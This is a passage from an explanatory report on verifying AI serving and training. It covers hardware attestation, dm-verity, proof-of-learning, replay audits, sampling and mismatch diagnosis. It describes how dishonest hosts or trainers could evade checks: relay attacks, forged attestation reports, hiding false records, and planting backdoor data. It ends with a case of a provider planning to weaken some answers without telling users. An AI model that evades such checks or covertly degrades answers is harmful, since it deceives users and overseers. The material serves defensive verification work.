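A part of the Linux kernel called dm-verity enforces the match. Whenever vLLM reads a block of the weights, dm-verity hashes the block and checks it against the tree. If the result doesn't lead to the expected root, vLLM gets a read error instead of the data. The start-up report covers both the weights' expected hash and the code that checks them, so it can cover weights that the machine has not yet read. Because dm-verity checks every read, it also detects changes the host makes to the disk after the download, which a single signature check right after the download would miss.

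Each node of the tree holds 128 hashes, so a 140-gigabyte model needs only four levels, and Tinfoil reports that the tree adds about 0.8% to the size of the image. Packing the 554-gigabyte Kimi K2 took 13 minutes and 25 seconds. Loading a model from a fast drive takes about 80% longer with the checks on. After that, the server no longer reads the weights from disk, so replies are no slower, but dm-verity would not detect a bit that flips later in the GPU's memory.

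These are the company's own figures, but outsiders can recompute the root if the weights are public, as with Sable's commitment. For a closed model, the bank can at least see whether the root has changed since last month.

The bank also has to know what the measured software does, because a matching hash is of little use if the program can load an adapter from elsewhere. Cai and colleagues conclude that customers need open-source serving software and a trustworthy way to obtain the expected hashes.

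### Overhead and existing deployments

Confidential mode barely slows the GPU's arithmetic. The slowdown comes from encrypting traffic between the processor and the GPU, and between GPUs. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) found that each command to start a piece of work on a B200 took 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode and 3.45 without it. A simulated decoding step with about 181 such commands took 6.4 milliseconds instead of 2.6. When they recorded the whole step in advance and submitted it as one unit, it took 2.59 milliseconds instead of 2.50.

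This explains much of the variation in published figures. Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, measured losses of about 1 to 3% on well-configured servers and 30 to 40% on serving software with default settings. Training on eight GPUs was 10 to 13% slower because the GPUs constantly exchange encrypted data.

*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, 2025) and *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) report tests on the older H100. Cai and colleagues have also tested the H100, and NVIDIA has tested its own B300.

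| Test | GPU | Model | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek | H100 | Llama 2 family | 4–8%, less with larger batches and inputs |
| Cai and colleagues | H100 | Llama-3-8B | 15% with one request, 3% with 64 |
| Wang and colleagues | H100 | Mistral-7B | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 17.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 | About 1.5% |
| NVIDIA | B300s | Qwen3.5-397B | 1.0–7.5% |

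Wang and colleagues report losses of 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide the difference by the slower speed, whereas the table divides it by the ordinary speed. Their users also waited 22 to 28% longer for the first token. The lowest figures come from a company that sells confidential computing and from the chip maker, so a host should probably plan for larger losses until it has tested its own setup.

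Customers can already rent such machines. Google Cloud, where Wang and colleagues ran their tests, offers H100s with Intel's confidential virtual machines. Meta also uses attestation in Private Processing, a system for WhatsApp.

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes work, then still at the research stage, on keeping weights and users' data secret. Since not every AI chip fully supports confidential computing, the design relies on a small program called a loader, which runs in its own virtual machine. Only the loader handles decrypted data, and it accepts only programs that several engineers have reviewed. A TPM measures the loader's machine, and a key server releases the decryption keys if the measurement is correct. Most of the serving software runs outside that machine and can change often without endangering the secrets. But this is a drawback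 for the bank's purposes, because a report on the loader alone would not show that the software outside it followed the specification.

Anthropic has also considered having the loader require a safety classifier's signature before it runs a request. Attestation could then show that the host had not bypassed the classifier, but not that the classifier's decision was correct.

### Faults, wrong answers and diverted requests

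A valid report shows which software a machine loaded, but that software may be faulty. Gu and colleagues point out that firmware with a genuine NVIDIA signature can still have security holes, and NVIDIA says its design does not protect against weaknesses in the application. If Anthropic's sampling bug had been in an attested release, every report would still have matched the reference values for that release. Attestation also would not have stopped the assistant from telling the customer $1,200.

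A report also describes only one machine, which may not be the one that answers. The host could run the approved model on one attested server and a cheaper model on fifty others, then show the bank a genuine report from the attested server while sending most questions to the others.

To prevent this, the attested server can create a key pair inside its protected memory and include a hash of the public key in its report. If the bank encrypts its questions with that public key, the other servers can't read them. Web services usually do something similar by tying the report to TLS, the protocol that secures web connections.

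This link is hard to get right. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which tested seven ways of tying a report to a connection. None prevented a relay, in which the client checks a legitimate server but encrypts its data for a malicious one. WhatsApp's Private Processing was among the affected systems.

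In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) is less pessimistic. He argues that if the report covers the server's certificate and the protected software has no leaks of its own, a relay works only with a private key extracted from the hardware, and extracting one takes physical access. In *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose tying the attestation to the fresh key the server creates for each connection, and holding back outgoing traffic until the check succeeds. Whichever method the bank uses, it should check the connection that carries its questions as well as the server's report.

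### When the prover owns the machine

Researchers have broken the protection of Intel and AMD processors several times after gaining physical access to a server. Sakurai explains that an attacker who does this on Intel's systems can extract the key that signs reports and then forge them. SecurityWeek reports that such an attack also defeats GPU attestation, which relies on the confidential virtual machine. The forged report carries a genuine signature, so the bank's ordinary checks would accept it.

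The makers don't consider this a flaw they have to fix. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigation because physical attacks are outside what SEV-SNP is meant to withstand. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position, and Intel separately advises anyone relying on a machine to understand how well it is physically protected. Sakurai thinks a real fix would require new memory-encryption hardware and doesn't expect it soon.

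That position is reasonable for a company that rents servers from a large cloud provider and mainly fears other tenants or a rogue administrator, since physical security keeps most attackers away from the hardware. It is much less reassuring when the purpose is to check the host, because the party with a motive to cheat then controls access to the building and can work on the machine in private for as long as it likes.

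Some attacks don't need physical access. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes a flaw, disclosed by ETH Zurich in April 2026, that let a malicious host forge AMD reports using software alone. AMD has issued firmware updates, so a verifier can guard against this flaw by rejecting machines that report older firmware.

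The current remedy for physical attacks is to establish who controls the machine. In Sakurai's scheme, an organisation signs the unique identifier of each processor in its data centres. The verifier compares the signed identifier with the one in the attestation evidence, which adds about five milliseconds. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), a draft by Intel engineers, describes a similar signed statement of ownership.

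These statements help if the bank's host rents its servers from a cloud company that the bank trusts, because the host can't pass off a machine on its own premises as one of that company's. If the host owns the data centre, the statement only confirms that the host, the party under suspicion, controls the machine. Sakurai's scheme explicitly assumes that the organisation guards its own hardware. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, another project he describes, suits this case better because its members are independent of one another and can witness a machine's location in person or attach tamper-evident radio tags. Registering a machine this way costs more.

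The bank must also trust the chip makers, who could use their root keys to certify a fake chip as genuine. A bank may accept that, but a rival state checking compliance with a treaty probably would not.

### Attestation compared with replay and proof

| | Replay | Cryptographic proof | Attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra computing | Up to one more run per checked reply, and less if a single prefill is enough | About 72 times ordinary prompt processing with FlashProve | About 1 to 18% of throughput in most tests, but 30 to 40% if badly configured |
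| What the verifier has to trust | Its own copy of the model and its own hardware | The cryptography, the checking program and the source of the commitment | The chip maker, the measured software and whoever guards the machine |
| Secrecy of the weights | The verifier, or a facility it trusts, needs them | The host can keep them hidden | They stay in protected memory unless somebody breaks the hardware |
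| What a pass establishes | The reply fits the specified computation, exactly or within a tolerance | The committed model, usually an integer version, produces the reply | The machine loaded the expected software and, with a scheme like Modelwrap, the expected weights |

Attestation is the only one of these methods that works with secret weights and adds little enough overhead to use on every reply. It also gives the least direct evidence about any single reply, because the bank infers that the computation was correct from the software that was supposed to perform it. The bank could depend less on the hardware by replaying a small sample of the replies. To replay them exactly, the bank's machine would probably have to run in confidential mode too. Asad and Grunseid note that this mode blocks a feature some GPU routines use to combine results across GPUs, so the software falls back on other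 routines, which may add numbers in a different order.

If the model is closed, the auditor could replay the computation in an attested machine on its own premises, using weights that the owner has encrypted. This would stop the host from tampering with the hardware doing the check, but the auditor could use its physical access to try to extract the owner's weights.

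## Checking a training run

The methods so far can show that a host runs the approved model, but not how that model was trained. Suppose the bank pays a company to fine-tune an open-weight model on 6,400 past customer conversations. The company could skip part of the training to save money, or slip in examples that recommend a partner's insurance, and still deliver weights that seem to work. The bank can hash the delivered weights, but it has no known-good hash to compare against, and the only way to get one is to train the model again.

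If the company processes the conversations in batches of 32, one pass through them takes 200 steps. In each step, a computer measures the model's error on the batch, called the loss, and works out how the loss would change with each weight, called the gradient. It then updates every weight:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

Each step of a training run starts from the weights that the previous step produced. A verifier can check a finished reply in one pass, but it needs the weights from step 149 to check step 150.

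Rounding differences also build up from step to step. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained the same models on three types of GPU with the same software and seed. Repeated runs on one type of GPU matched exactly, but the weights of models trained on different types drifted further apart as training went on.

### Commit, draw and replay

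An auditor can avoid repeating the whole run by replaying parts of it:

1. Before training, the trainer commits to the data and its order, the code, the settings, the starting weights and the random seed.
2. During training, it saves checkpoints at regular intervals and adds a hash of each step to a chain.
3. After the last step, it seals the record by publishing the final hash.
4. The auditor then draws segments of the run at random.
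5. The trainer hands over the checkpoint and data for each segment. The auditor checks them against the hashes and replays the segment.
6. The auditor compares the result with the trainer's record, either exactly or within a tolerance.

A checkpoint has to contain more than the weights. *REPLAYAUDIT* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) also stores the running averages that the training algorithm keeps for each weight, the state of the random number generator, and the run's position in the data and in the learning-rate schedule. If any of these is missing, an honest run may fail the replay.

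As with sampled proofs, the auditor must choose checkpoints at random only after the trainer has committed to them. *SciCheck* (2026) takes its random numbers from a source such as the next block of a blockchain, which doesn't exist yet when the trainer commits. It repeats the selection after every pass through the data, so the trainer can then delete the checkpoints that the auditor didn't choose.

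According to *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026), which studies reinforcement learning, an intact hash chain and an exact replay of the model's environment show that nobody altered the record after it was made, but they don't show that the claimed training procedure produced it. The auditor therefore has to replay the weight updates too.

A false step is also easy to miss. If the company skips step 51 but computes steps 52 to 200 correctly from the resulting weights, every segment that starts after step 51 will pass. Xia and colleagues calculate that checking ten of 200 steps at random has a 5% chance of catching a false step if there is only one, a 22.8% chance of catching at least one if there are five, and a 40.9% chance if there are ten. The auditor would have to check 180 steps to have a 90% chance of catching a single false one. Sampling therefore works better against a trainer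 that skips a lot of work than against one that plants a backdoor, which may take only a few examples.

### Proof-of-learning and its tolerance

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) describes an early version of this procedure. The trainer stores the model's weights at intervals, along with signatures of the data used. For each pass through the data, the verifier reruns the segments with the largest weight changes, because honest updates tend to be small and a forged record is likely to contain jumps. The verifier accepts a segment if its own result is within a tolerance of the stored weights.

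Jia and colleagues also required evidence of where training started. Otherwise, someone could steal a finished model, train it for a few more steps, and claim to have started from lucky random weights. Random starting weights have to pass a statistical test, and an existing model used as the starting point needs its own proof.

They argued that forging a record would take at least as much computation as training. Other researchers soon published a counter-example, and all seven original authors then co-wrote *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022), which found forgeries that needed less computation and worked more reliably. The paper explains that the tolerance has to be wide enough to accept honest hardware noise but narrow enough to reject a forgery. Nobody could describe precisely how that noise affects training, so nobody could prove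 that a given tolerance met both requirements. Checking only some of the updates created a further weakness, because a trainer could influence which ones the verifier chose. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed a robust version of proof-of-learning as future work.

Drawing segments at random after the seal prevents the trainer from influencing the choice, but the difficulty with the tolerance remains. SciCheck still measures the distance between the replay's final weights and the recorded weights, relative to how far the weights moved during the segment. *OVIG* (2026) has a committee replay segments on its own hardware, and also expects small differences between honest parties.

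### Exact replay on different hardware

Srivastava and colleagues remove the tolerance by making the auditor's rounding match the trainer's. The trainer computes in a more precise format than the finished model needs, such as 64 bits, and rounds the result of each layer to 32 bits. This removes most hardware differences, but some remain when two GPUs' results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary.

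Suppose both parties round to two decimals, and the trainer's GPU gives 0.12501 while the auditor's gives 0.12499. The trainer would get 0.13 and the auditor 0.12, so the trainer logs that it rounded up, and the auditor rounds up too. The trainer must log the direction only when a result is near a rounding boundary, such as 0.125. If the results are 0.12001 and 0.11999, both already round to 0.12, but an auditor who copied the trainer and rounded down would get 0.11.

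With this method, every pairing of the three GPU types produced identical weights for an image classifier with 23 million parameters and for GPT-2 with 117 million. The auditor had to correct only about 20 to 25 values per step. The trainer can't tell in advance which values those will be, so it logs far more, about 20 megabytes per step for GPT-2. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times.

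The auditor in this scheme repeats the entire run and builds a Merkle tree of its checkpoints. If the tree's root differs from the trainer's, a binary search finds the first checkpoint that differs, in at most eight comparisons for 200 checkpoints. A judge then has to repeat only the training between that checkpoint and the previous one.

A dishonest trainer could exploit the log by trying different rounding directions and keeping the model it likes best. Srivastava and colleagues argue that the trainer can't plant an arbitrary backdoor this way, because every candidate still comes from the declared data and settings. They leave a full analysis to future work and do not cover training spread over many machines.

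Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *Open-1B*, did. Their company, Gensyn, trained a language model with 1.61 billion parameters on 48 H100 GPUs, in such a way that anyone can replay a step on a single NVIDIA GPU, Apple chip or ordinary processor. To make this possible, they fixed choices that usually depend on the hardware:

- Every sum has a set order, both within a GPU and when the 48 GPUs combine their gradients.
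- Multiplying two numbers and adding a third always rounds twice, though many chips can round once.
- Extremely small numbers count as zero everywhere, because Apple's GPUs treat them that way.
- Each random number depends only on the seed and its position in the sequence.
- The data forms a single stream, with the same order however many GPUs share it.

The run took 80,957 steps and covered 400 billion tokens. Gensyn published a hash for every step and a checkpoint every hundred steps. Training stopped several times for engineering reasons and resumed from earlier checkpoints. The team used the hashes of the repeated steps to validate each restart.

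Training took 27.8 days, and one H100 would need more than three years to repeat it. Donaghy and colleagues therefore want many auditors to certify a few steps each. They describe the final hash as definitive proof of how Gensyn trained the model, but outsiders can rely on it only once independent auditors have together replayed every step.

On Gensyn's six servers, the reproducible software ran about five times slower than an optimised ordinary version, and hashing added about six seconds to each step, or 21% of the total time. Partly for this reason, Gensyn trained Open-1B on a tenth as many tokens as were used for OLMo 2 1B, a similar open model. Open-1B scored 50.1 on a set of ten standard tests, compared with 61.5 for OLMo 2 1B.

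Exact replay also reproduces mistakes. In an earlier attempt, a faulty routine gave zero gradients for part of the attention layers. An auditor using the same routine would have computed the same zeros, so the hashes would have matched.

### ReplayAudit on fine-tuning runs

An auditor with the same type of GPU and the same software as the trainer can replay training exactly without rounding logs or special arithmetic for every chip. ReplayAudit, the system of Xia and colleagues, does this for fine-tuning that trains only a small adapter. In separate tests on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, all 2,100 replayed steps matched bit for bit.

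For a 7-billion-parameter model, ReplayAudit made training 13.4% slower with texts of 512 tokens, 25.9% slower with 1,024 and 49.9% slower with 2,048. Almost all of the slowdown came from GPU routines that add numbers in a fixed order. Hashing and saving the records added less than 1%.

In one trial, the researchers planted three faults in a 100-step run: a false loss report, a false report of how far the weights had moved, and a skipped update. The auditor drew ten steps and accepted the first seven it checked. It rejected the eighth, where the trainer had reported that the weights did not move but the replay showed movement of about 0.085. Targeted checks caught the other two faults. Training took about six minutes, and the audit took nearly two and a half.

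ReplayAudit is meant to reduce the number of checks by looking first at suspicious steps. It ranks the steps by changes in the reported loss and by how far the weights moved, and takes about 80% of its sample from the top 15%. The table compares this method with uniform sampling on 100-step runs of a smaller model, when the auditor wants at least a 90% chance of drawing a false step.

| Planted fault | Steps checked, uniform draw | Steps checked, guided draw | Change in median audit time |
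|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate four times too high in five steps | 37 | 12 | −49% |
| Learning rate four times too high in ten steps | 20 | 6 | −67% |
| Five skipped updates | 37 | 46 | +38% |

The guided draw did worse on skipped updates because none of them ranked in the top 15%. The researchers used their knowledge of the planted faults to set the sample sizes, which a real auditor couldn't do. A dishonest trainer could report smooth values to keep its false steps out of the top 15%, so the uniform draw is the safer basis for a guarantee.

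### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

Replay requires the auditor to see the data and the weights. A zero-knowledge proof can keep both hidden, but it has to cover the gradients and updates as well as the forward pass. *zkDL* (2023) claims to provide the first such proof for deep learning. According to *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), a proof of fine-tuning can rule out swapped examples, skipped or reordered updates, and changed settings.

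These proofs already work for single fine-tuning steps on fairly large models. According to a survey by Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, VeriLoRA proves one adapter update on models of 3 to 13 billion parameters in 122 to 249 seconds. That is about a thousand times as long as the update itself takes, and proving the bank's 200 steps at that speed would take roughly 7 to 14 hours. Another system, zkLLMPoT, proves only that a finished model reaches a claimed score on inputs that the auditor chooses. The computation it needs doesn't grow with the number of training steps, but the proof shows little about how the trainer reached that score.

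Nobody has built anything comparable for training a leading model from scratch, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a design. The trainer would commit to its data, architecture and starting weights, and its GPUs would hash selected intermediate values at every step. Devices controlled by the auditor would hash the traffic between servers, so that the trainer couldn't invent a run. The trainer would rerun any step the auditor picked and prove that randomly chosen values were correct in the GPU's own floating-point arithmetic.

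With 4,605 sampled values, the proof would almost certainly expose an error that affects at least 1% of all values. If only one value in a million were wrong, a sample of that size would include a wrong value about 0.5% of the time. The design could also keep a running total of the computation used, to show that a run stayed below a legal threshold.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the scheme would add 2 to 10% to the cost of training a 405-billion-parameter model, and that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months. Both figures depend on thirteen unsolved problems. The riskiest is proving the gradient computation of a full language model in native floating-point arithmetic. Nobody has done this yet, and if it fails, the scheme would have to be redesigned. Another is telling hardware faults from cheating, since an honest run of that size may contain 100 to 1,000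 silent errors. The design doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models or reinforcement learning, both of which matter for today's leading systems.

### Harmful data and undeclared runs

A trainer can follow its declared procedure exactly and still train on harmful data. If the company openly lists the insurance examples in the dataset it commits to, every replay and every proof will pass. Xia and colleagues exclude this case from what ReplayAudit is meant to catch. Donaghy and colleagues say that an audit doesn't remove biases but does establish which data they could have come from.

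Someone still has to judge that data. The bank could read 6,400 conversations, but Open-1B's dataset contains 332 million documents, too many for people to read. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest proving that a public classifier flags no more than a stated share of a random sample, though the proof would be only as good as the classifier.

An audit also covers only the run that the trainer declared. The company might have trained ten versions with different seeds and declared the one whose advice suited it best, or trained another model that it never mentioned.

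## Choosing how much to check and acting on a mismatch

Few verifiers can replay everything, so most will check a random sample of replies or training steps. The bank then has to decide how many to check and what to do when one doesn't match.

### How many records to draw

Suppose a share *p* of the host's records is false. A record drawn at random is sound with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* such records are all sound with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The chance of drawing at least one false record is therefore

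1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

Cankaya applies this formula to a host that falsifies 0.1% of its records. A sample of 3,200 records misses all the false ones with probability 0.999³²⁰⁰, or about 4%, so it has about a 96% chance of catching at least one. The total number of records doesn't appear in the formula, so the same sample size works as well for a billion records as for a million. If the host falsifies 0.01% of its records, a sample of 32,000 gives the verifier the same chance of catching at least one.

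If somebody alters only one of a million replies, a sample of 3,200 has about a 0.3% chance of including it, and the verifier would have to check 950,000 replies to have a 95% chance of finding it. A sample of 3,200 would catch a host that sends a tenth of its traffic to a cheaper model, but it would almost certainly miss one reply altered to sell insurance to one wealthy customer. If the bank knows which replies matter most, it can check all of those and sample the rest.

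The formula also assumes that the check identifies every false record it examines. If it identifies only 80% of them, *p* effectively falls to 0.08%, and the chance of detection with 3,200 samples falls from 96% to 92%.

Cankaya estimates the computing needed to check records from a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. Checking 3,200 records of 6,000 tokens each takes about 3.8 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, which three server CPUs could perform in a day. Checking 32,000 records of 100,000 tokens each would take about 275 CPUs. According to Cankaya, imitating a GPU's rounding in software multiplies both figures by at least ten.

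That factor may be optimistic. At the speed of Hawkeye, a slow emulator by Badash and colleagues, even the smaller workload would need about 16,000 Apple M4 Pro processors running for a day. Faster code would help, but a verifier who can get the host's type of GPU should probably use that instead of an emulator.

### Settling false alarms

A check with a tolerance sometimes rejects honest work. At the 1% false-alarm limit in the stricter measure of Karvonen and colleagues, a bank that checks 3,200 honest batches a day gets about 32 false alarms. If the host also falsifies 0.1% of batches and the check catches them all, the bank gets about 35 alarms, of which about three are real.

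The bank needs a second check that differs from the first, such as an exact replay on the host's type of GPU under the recorded conditions. Repeating the first check wouldn't help much, because the rounding difference between two types of GPU is usually the same each time. If the record is complete and the computation repeatable, an honest batch will match bit for bit in the replay, and the bank can dismiss the alarm. Only about 35 batches need this more demanding check, instead of 3,200. The second check can't catch false batches that the first one passed, so the first threshold should be strict enough to produce some false alarms.

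Companies that train large models already work this way to find faulty chips. *Gemini 2.5* (Gemini Team, 2025) reports that Google's training system immediately repeated any step with suspicious measurements and compared checksums from each chip. It replayed about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those replays revealed hardware corruption. In 100,000 steps, that would be 250 replays and 15 faults. The other 94% of replays were false alarms, which was acceptable because repeating a step was quick and engineers could identify a faulty chip within minutes instead of hours.

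*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system at ByteDance. Its first check is like Freivalds', but always uses a vector of ones. A dishonest prover could easily defeat a fixed vector, but errors from a faulty chip aren't chosen to escape detection. If the two sides of the check differ by more than a threshold, the system saves the relevant numbers, repeats the calculation while the GPU would otherwise be idle, and compares the results bit for bit. Together with checks on calculations that training repeats anyway, this slowed training by 0.86%.

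### Blocking a result or auditing it later

A blocking gate holds each result until the check passes. The bank can instead release replies immediately and audit a sample later. By then customers have already read the replies, so the bank uses the audit to decide whether to keep using the host.

Blocking requires a check on every result and makes the customer wait, nearly four minutes for a full FlashProve batch. A 1% false-alarm rate would also hold back one honest result in a hundred. Some checks can't support blocking. Token-DiFR, for example, may need thousands of tokens to detect a subtle change, so it can flag a batch of replies without showing which reply was wrong.

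These drawbacks matter less when an action is hard to undo. The bank can correct a mistake in the assistant's explanation of a mortgage the next day, but if the assistant transfers $200,000 to a house seller, the money may be gone by then. It is worth delaying the transfer a few minutes to check it.

*The verification.\* Constraint Family* (Krausz, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, proposes a format for blocking gates. Before an AI agent acts on a factual claim, it needs a signed receipt showing that the claim is supported, has confidence above a threshold, and withstood an adversarial test. The agent must stop if the receipt is missing, expired or malformed, or if nobody ran the adversarial test. The recipient recomputes the decision from the signed inputs, so it doesn't have to trust the issuer to have applied the rule correctly, but it still has to trust the issuer's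 confidence figure.

A gate that stops on every error also stops whenever the verifier breaks down. Stopping is reasonable for a house purchase but dangerous for an assistant that blocks stolen cards, so the card service needs another route, such as a bank employee.

Training is easier to undo because the trainer saves checkpoints. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes another ByteDance system that removes a suspect group of machines and restarts training from the latest verified checkpoint within an hour. While training continues, engineers take up to another hour to confirm which GPU was faulty. If the suspicion was wrong, the company has only left some healthy machines idle for a while.

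### Finding the cause of a mismatch

A confirmed mismatch shows that something differed from the specification, but not why. The verifier should first save the record, including which machine produced it, so that a repair doesn't erase the evidence. It can then look for causes in this order, which puts common causes and easy checks first:

1. a changed version or setting;
2. a fault in the serving software;
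3. a hardware fault;
4. tampering.

Comparing the current manifest with the approved one can reveal within minutes that a version or setting has changed. Such changes can be small. In April 2026, Anthropic added a system prompt instruction to make replies less wordy, then removed it four days later because, together with other prompt changes, it had made the model worse at coding.

Serving faults can take much longer to find. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes overlapping faults in August and September 2025. In one, which began on August 5, Anthropic sent some requests for its model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer prompts, which gave worse replies. This affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread its traffic across servers raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour.

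On August 25, a misconfiguration gave high probabilities to tokens that should have been rare, which caused the stray Thai and Chinese characters. At about the same time, new sampling code exposed a compiler bug that sometimes removed the most likely token. Karvonen and colleagues describe these as one bug, but Anthropic describes them as separate problems.

Users complained from early August, but Anthropic opened an investigation only late that month and was still rolling out fixes in mid-September. Its benchmarks did not show the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The faults caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints seemed to contradict each other. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to reproduce the problem.

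Random replay might have exposed the routing fault much sooner. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, a random sample of 300 has about a 91% chance of including at least one misrouted request. The replay would have to run on a correctly configured server, and the check would have to be sensitive enough to detect the difference in a single reply.

The compiler bug also shows why a mismatch that disappears may still need an explanation. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its software sometimes dropped the most likely token at a temperature of 0, and added a workaround. In August 2025, its engineers fixed what they believed was the cause and removed the workaround. The workaround had also been hiding the deeper bug.

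If versions, settings and software all seem correct, a chip may be producing wrong numbers without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites earlier reports of this from large training runs. Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days to silent data corruption, and Google estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini.

Lei and colleagues found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours. That is about one incident per two million GPU-hours, or one every eight days in a cluster of 10,000 GPUs. At the same rate, a server with eight GPUs would have one about every 28 years. A hardware fault is therefore an unlikely explanation for a mismatch on one rented server, but an ordinary one in a large data centre. Only three of the 18 incidents caused a visible training failure.

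A faulty GPU may work correctly nearly all the time. Lei and colleagues trained the same small model 50 times on one such GPU, and only one run gave a different result. Zheng and colleagues found that some GPUs repeated their error in every replay and others in as few as one replay in 100 million. Replaying a record once and getting the right answer therefore doesn't show that the machine that produced the record is free of faults.

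Standard stress tests missed more than 60% of the defective GPUs at ByteDance, because many failed only with particular operations and numbers. Temperature readings and memory-error counts looked normal. Zheng and colleagues instead replay the training work. They give two halves of the cluster the same data and compare hashes of the values that pass between groups of layers. They then compare the group that differs with a healthy group, layer by layer, to identify the defective GPU. The first stage adds less than 4% to running time, whereas checking every operation across the whole cluster would make it about eight times as long. This method had identified 40 defective GPUs by the time they wrote.

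Software and hardware faults are easy to confuse. Zheng and colleagues report that engineers often spend days or weeks looking for a software bug before they suspect a faulty chip. By contrast, Lei and colleagues traced one apparent hardware fault to training software that had read invalid data and then written outside its allotted memory.

Tampering comes last because it can look like any of the other causes. A host that altered one reply can rerun the request honestly and blame a temporary hardware fault. A pattern across many mismatches is better evidence of the cause than any single mismatch. Lei and colleagues found that faults recurred on the same GPUs, so mismatches caused by hardware should cluster by machine. Those caused by software should cluster by version, setting or batch size. If the mismatches instead cluster around questions about insurance, and the altered replies all favour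 the host's partner, an innocent explanation is unlikely.

A customer can stop using the host without proving that a mismatch was deliberate. A treaty inspector usually can't drop the matter so easily, and should agree with the other side in advance on how long it has to explain a mismatch and what evidence it must produce.

### How the gate itself can fail

A gate can work as designed and still make the wrong comparison. If the bank's host installs an approved update but the bank keeps the old manifest, every reply may fail even though the host is running approved software. The opposite error, missing a fault because the system tested isn't the one in service, is harder to notice. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic missed the 2026 problems in testing partly because its employees were using different versions of the software from its customers.

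Expiry dates help with this. Krausz's draft sets separate dates for the signature, the calibration of the confidence score, and the evidence. A single date for everything would have to be the earliest of the three. An auditor may use expired evidence to judge a past action, but an agent must not use it to approve a new one.

The verifier's computation may also have the same fault as the prover's. Anthropic's compiler bug appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, so a replay that copied those conditions was the most likely to repeat it. The faulty operation gave correct results on CPUs, so an independent reference could have exposed the bug, though the comparison would have needed a tolerance for small numerical differences. A different implementation is therefore better at detecting a fault that both runs share, although exact replay is better at showing that the runs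 were the same.

Hardware comparisons have a similar weakness. Because any GPU might be defective, Zheng and colleagues compare groups of GPUs with each other and add a third group if two disagree. If every group had the same corruption, the comparison would miss it, and detecting it would require machines already known to be good. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* adds that exact arithmetic removes false alarms caused by rounding, but the chip that computes the checksum can still fail.

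The sampling formula fails if the prover chooses the records. A host with 1,000 false records among a million can offer 3,200 correct ones, and the chance of detection is then zero instead of 96%. The same happens if the host can predict which requests the bank will check, so here too the random draw has to come after the host commits.

A dishonest host can also avoid detection through records with missing inputs. Suppose the host failed to log the system prompt for 1% of its requests, and the bank skips those requests because it can't replay them. The host can then hide all its false replies among them. The bank should count a record it can't replay as a failed check, or at least limit how many it will excuse.

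Complete logs, however, contain customers' private questions, and Anthropic's engineers ran into this conflict in 2025. If the bank keeps its own copy of each question and reply, the host doesn't have to store the text for later audits. But the bank never sees the batch size or any text the host adds, so the host still has to log those when the request runs.

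## What rules about model behaviour need from verification

Suppose a regulator tests the bank's assistant, approves it, and forbids it to steer customers towards a partner's insurance. If the host can change the assistant the next day without anyone noticing, the rule may achieve nothing. This worry leads to a general argument that verification is a precondition for governing AI:

1. A rule about model behaviour binds a particular system.
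2. The rule can work only if somebody can find out whether that system complies.
3. Evaluators find this out through tests, and their results apply to the system in service only if it is the one they tested.
4. Rules about model behaviour therefore need a way to verify which system is running.

The premises hold for some rules but not for others. A dispute over one of Anthropic's models in June 2026 is relevant to all of them.

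### The Claude Fable case

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a system card, a 319-page document on the model's tests and safeguards. Fable runs behind classifiers, which are programs that check requests for risky topics. If a request concerned cybersecurity or biology, for example, the user saw a notice and got an answer from a weaker model. Fable would still answer requests about building frontier language models, but Anthropic would make those answers worse without telling the user.

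Willison (2026) reproduces the original wording, which Anthropic has since replaced. The company planned to weaken the answers by changing the prompt, steering the model's internal values, or adding a small set of fine-tuned weights. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) still explains that the company restricts these requests because it worries about speeding up other developers, whose systems may be as risky as its own but less well guarded.

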